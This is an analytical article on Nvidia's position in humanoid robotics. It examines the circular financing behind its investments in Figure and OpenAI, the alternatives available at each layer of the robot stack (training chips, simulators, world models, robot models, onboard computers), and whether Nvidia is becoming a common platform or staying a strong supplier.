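An investor that also sells equipment can end up paying for its own sales. Critics raised this objection in 2025, when Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would then buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, according to GamesBeat. The money goes out as an investment and returns as revenue, which makes demand look stronger than it is.

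Figure is the clearest case in robotics. Nvidia owns shares in Figure and in Nscale. Nscale owns shares in Figure, which has agreed to rent Nvidia GPUs from Nscale. Suppose Nvidia does invest another $1 billion, Figure spends all of it on the Nscale contract, and half of that reaches Nvidia. If I is the investment, s the share that returns as hardware sales and m Nvidia's gross margin, the net cost to Nvidia before tax is

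I(1 − ms)

If Nvidia bought $1 billion of Figure's shares and the deal brought it $500 million in extra sales, its net cost would be $625 million. This assumes a 75% margin on those sales, about what Nvidia earned last quarter.

This calculation assumes that Figure would not have bought the processors without Nvidia's money. If Figure would have rented them anyway, or another customer would have taken them, Nvidia's investment adds nothing to sales, and the shares cost the full $1 billion. Kress said in August that Nvidia expected to be short of supply at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. Figure's first GPUs are due in the second half of 2027. While the shortage lasts, a GPU that goes to Figure is one that another customer can't have, so Nvidia doesn't need to fund customers to sell its GPUs.

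There is good evidence that robot companies need the processors regardless of who invests. Figure's robots succeeded far more often in unfamiliar homes when it trained them on human video, so it will want to train on more. Other investors also supplied most of the money in these rounds. World Labs sold itself to AMD even though Nvidia owned shares in it.

Kress acknowledged in August that "some will call this circular financing", referring to Nvidia's nearly $50 billion of investments in large AI laboratories. Part of her answer was that another customer can use the processors if a laboratory fails. The same applies to robotics, since a GPU in Texas can train language models as easily as Helix. Being able to reuse the processors protects their owner, but it does much less for Figure's other shareholders. If Nvidia's investment helped to set Figure's $39 billion price, those shareholders paid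 it partly on the judgement of a company that also profits from Figure's spending.

Nvidia also supports its customers without buying shares. It promises to pay for part of some smaller cloud companies' capacity, which helps them borrow, and in return takes a share of their rental income above a fixed level. "We get paid twice," Kress said. She named Nscale as one of the cloud companies Nvidia had helped, but didn't say whether the Figure contract works this way.

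### What a robot maker could use instead

A humanoid maker can replace Nvidia at every layer, but the work involved differs a great deal.

| Layer | Substitutes | Use by a humanoid maker | Main cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training processors | Google, AMD and Amazon chips | Indirect, through Google's robot models | Adapting and checking the training code |
| Simulator | MuJoCo | Agility, to check finished policies | Matching the virtual robot to the real one again |
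| World model | Models from Google or Runway, or the maker's own | 1X, with its own model | Post-training the new model on the robot's recordings |
| Robot model | Gemini Robotics 2, π0.5 | Apptronik; AGIBOT in tests | Adapting and retesting each task |
| Onboard computer | Qualcomm, Tesla and Chinese chips | VinMotion, Tesla, XPeng | New electronics, converted models, repeated safety tests |

#### Training processors

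Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, processors it designed itself. A humanoid that runs a Google model therefore relies on a model trained without Nvidia GPUs, even if the robot's maker never uses TPUs. This is the best evidence that an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs works for robots, but it is weaker evidence that a robot startup could do the same, because Google has had a decade to build software for its chips.

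Tesla's experience shows how hard it is to stop relying on Nvidia. The carmaker, which is developing a humanoid called Optimus, spent years developing its own training computer, Dojo. It disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025 and later revived the project. Meanwhile, it built a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs in Texas.

The choice of simulator also restricts the choice of processor. A company can move its upper-level model to AMD or Amazon chips and still need Nvidia GPUs to run Isaac Sim. Agility already uses Amazon's cloud and could rent Amazon's own training chips there, but it would have to keep Digit's balance training on Nvidia GPUs or move it to another simulator.

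#### The simulator

Google DeepMind maintains MuJoCo, a free and open-source simulator. Its MJX version runs on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and on Google's TPUs, so users aren't tied to one company's processors. Unitree publishes MuJoCo models of its robots, which saves a laboratory with a Unitree humanoid much of the work of switching to MuJoCo.

For a company with its own robot, the most work in switching simulators is matching the simulated body to the real one again. Agility spent six months doing this for Digit's feet. It would have a head start in MuJoCo because it already checks its policies there.

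MJX would also slow training. Even if it were only ten times slower than Newton, far less than the largest gap Nvidia measured, a training run that takes four days on Newton would take 40. Google DeepMind, which develops MJX, also helped to develop Newton, so it competes with Nvidia less directly than it seems to.

#### World models

World models are probably the easiest layer to replace. Cosmos produces ordinary video files, and a company keeps the clips it has already made. To switch, the company post-trains another video model on its robot's recordings and checks that the new clips improve the robot's policy as much as the old ones did.

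1X has not only switched but now uses its own world model to control NEO. Nvidia itself built DreamZero from an Alibaba video model, which suggests that a robot model doesn't depend on any particular video generator. Google, Runway and AMD's World Labs also offer alternatives, although scenes from World Labs' Marble can replace Cosmos only for some jobs.

#### Robot models

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, is GR00T's most complete competitor. Earlier versions controlled only a humanoid's upper body, but this one controls the whole body of Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik. In one demonstration, Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to some shelves and puts it in a bin (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Apollo 2 also ties knots and seals plastic bags, using the same type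 of Sharpa hand that Nvidia chose for its first reference robot.

Google divides the work between models, much as Nvidia did when it added a supervisor to GR00T 2. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans jobs that last several minutes, sends each step to the model that controls the robot, and tries to correct steps that fail. It can also coordinate several robots of different types. A smaller model, On-Device 2, runs on the robot without an internet connection.

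Parada acknowledges that the robots need to move faster and gives no success rates for the humanoid tasks, so it isn't possible to rank Google's model against GR00T 2. She thanks Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners. Nvidia lists Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as users of its own tools, and Agile Robots sells one of Nvidia's reference humanoids with GR00T installed. Neither company seems to want to depend on a single robot model.

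Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup that makes neither humanoids nor chips, has published the weights of its π0 and π0.5 models, so robot makers can adapt them on their own computers. Researchers at AGIBOT, a humanoid maker, have run π0.5 on a physical G1, and in their simulated tests it beat GR00T N1.7 in all four categories. Like most published work with GR00T, this is evidence of testing rather than of use on a production line.

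The first step in switching to another AI model, adapting it to the company's robot, now takes less time. Google adapts On-Device 2 to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If each example lasts 30 seconds, that is less than two hours of recording. Old recordings also remain useful, because they show the robot's movements rather than anything specific to the previous model.

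Reaching the reliability a factory needs takes much more work, judging by Generalist AI's hundreds of hours of task recordings. A company that switched models with 20 tasks already working would have to post-train and test the new one on all 20, and the new model would probably fail at some tasks the old one could do. Only early-access partners can use Google's two action models, so a maker that builds on them needs Google's continued agreement, whereas nobody can take back a maker's copy of GR00T N1.7 or π0.5.

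#### Onboard computers

Tesla's Optimus runs on a computer that Tesla originally designed for its cars. IRON, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, has three of the Turing chips that XPeng also uses in its cars. These are the strongest examples of humanoids without an Nvidia computer, and both companies make large numbers of cars.

A simple calculation explains why. If designing a chip costs F, a bought module costs p and the company's own costs c to make, the chip pays for itself after

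n = F / (p − c)

robots. Suppose F is $400 million and c is $1,000. At Nvidia's list price, n is about 100,000. A carmaker can reach that number in months by putting the same chip in its cars. Figure had built 1,000 of its current robot by November, and even AGIBOT had built only 20,000 robots of all kinds. For them, designing a chip would make sense only if it allowed the robot to do something that a bought one couldn't.

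A humanoid maker can also buy from Qualcomm, which makes processors for phones. In January 2026 Qualcomm introduced the Dragonwing IQ10, a processor for full-size humanoids. VinMotion, a Vietnamese company, has shown its Motion 2 humanoid with an earlier Qualcomm chip, the IQ9. Qualcomm also named Figure among the companies it was working with. That is a reason not to assume that Figure 03 contains an Nvidia processor, though it doesn't prove that any Figure robot contains a Qualcomm one.

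A robot maker that replaces Nvidia's chip with a competitor's has to fit new electronics, repeat its safety tests, convert its networks to number formats that the new chip handles quickly, and check that the robot still grasps as accurately as before. If it relies on GR00T, it would have to do the conversion without Nvidia's support.

### A common platform or a strong supplier

Huang, who resigned in November 2026, argued in March that Nvidia's products together are "the foundation for the robotics industry". Lebaredian says the company's role is to connect everyone from industrial giants to new startups. In this view, Nvidia is becoming for humanoids roughly what Windows became for PCs, a common base for companies with very different products.

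Rivals such as Figure, Agility and AGIBOT all appear on Nvidia's list of users. As more of them publish virtual robots, tasks and recordings in formats that Isaac accepts, a newcomer saves more time by choosing Isaac too. Skild AI is helping to improve a physics engine that its competitors can use, and members of the Cosmos Coalition contribute data to models that anyone can download, so building everything alone looks harder to justify with each release.

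Large companies with alternatives are also adopting Nvidia's tools. Kress announced in August that Amazon would adopt Omniverse, Cosmos, Isaac and Jetson for its warehouse robots. Amazon designs its own AI chips and employs many robotics engineers, so it is as able as any company to do without Nvidia's tools. Alibaba's cloud service is adding the same set of products for its customers in China. If free models become good enough, most robot makers will stop training their own, just as most phone makers stopped writing operating systems. Owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia a role in distributing those models, whoever makes them.

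Brett Adcock of Figure takes the other view, though he hasn't explicitly applied it to Nvidia. He ended the partnership with OpenAI because he thought a robot company had to own the model that controls its robots. Tesla goes further and designs the robot's computer too. On this view, Nvidia is an excellent supplier of things that its customers don't compete on. A warehouse manager pays for a robot that moves totes without dropping them, whichever simulator it was trained in. How well it does that depends on the maker's model, recordings and experience of the job.

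The leading companies' choices fit this view. Nvidia doesn't list Figure, Agility or Skild AI as adopting GR00T. 1X and Boston Dynamics use other Nvidia products but get their main models elsewhere. All five can benefit from free tools without giving up what distinguishes their robots. As Nvidia gives away more, its customers have less need to pay for anything except hardware.

Agility plans to rent out Digit for $8,500 a month, or $306,000 over three years. Nvidia's Jetson T5000 has a one-time price of $4,999, less than 2% of that. Nvidia's share will be higher, because Digit 5 uses a different Nvidia computer and Agility also pays for GPUs in the cloud. But most of the rent would go to Agility and the companies that make Digit's other parts, if Agility can get the robot to do the work.
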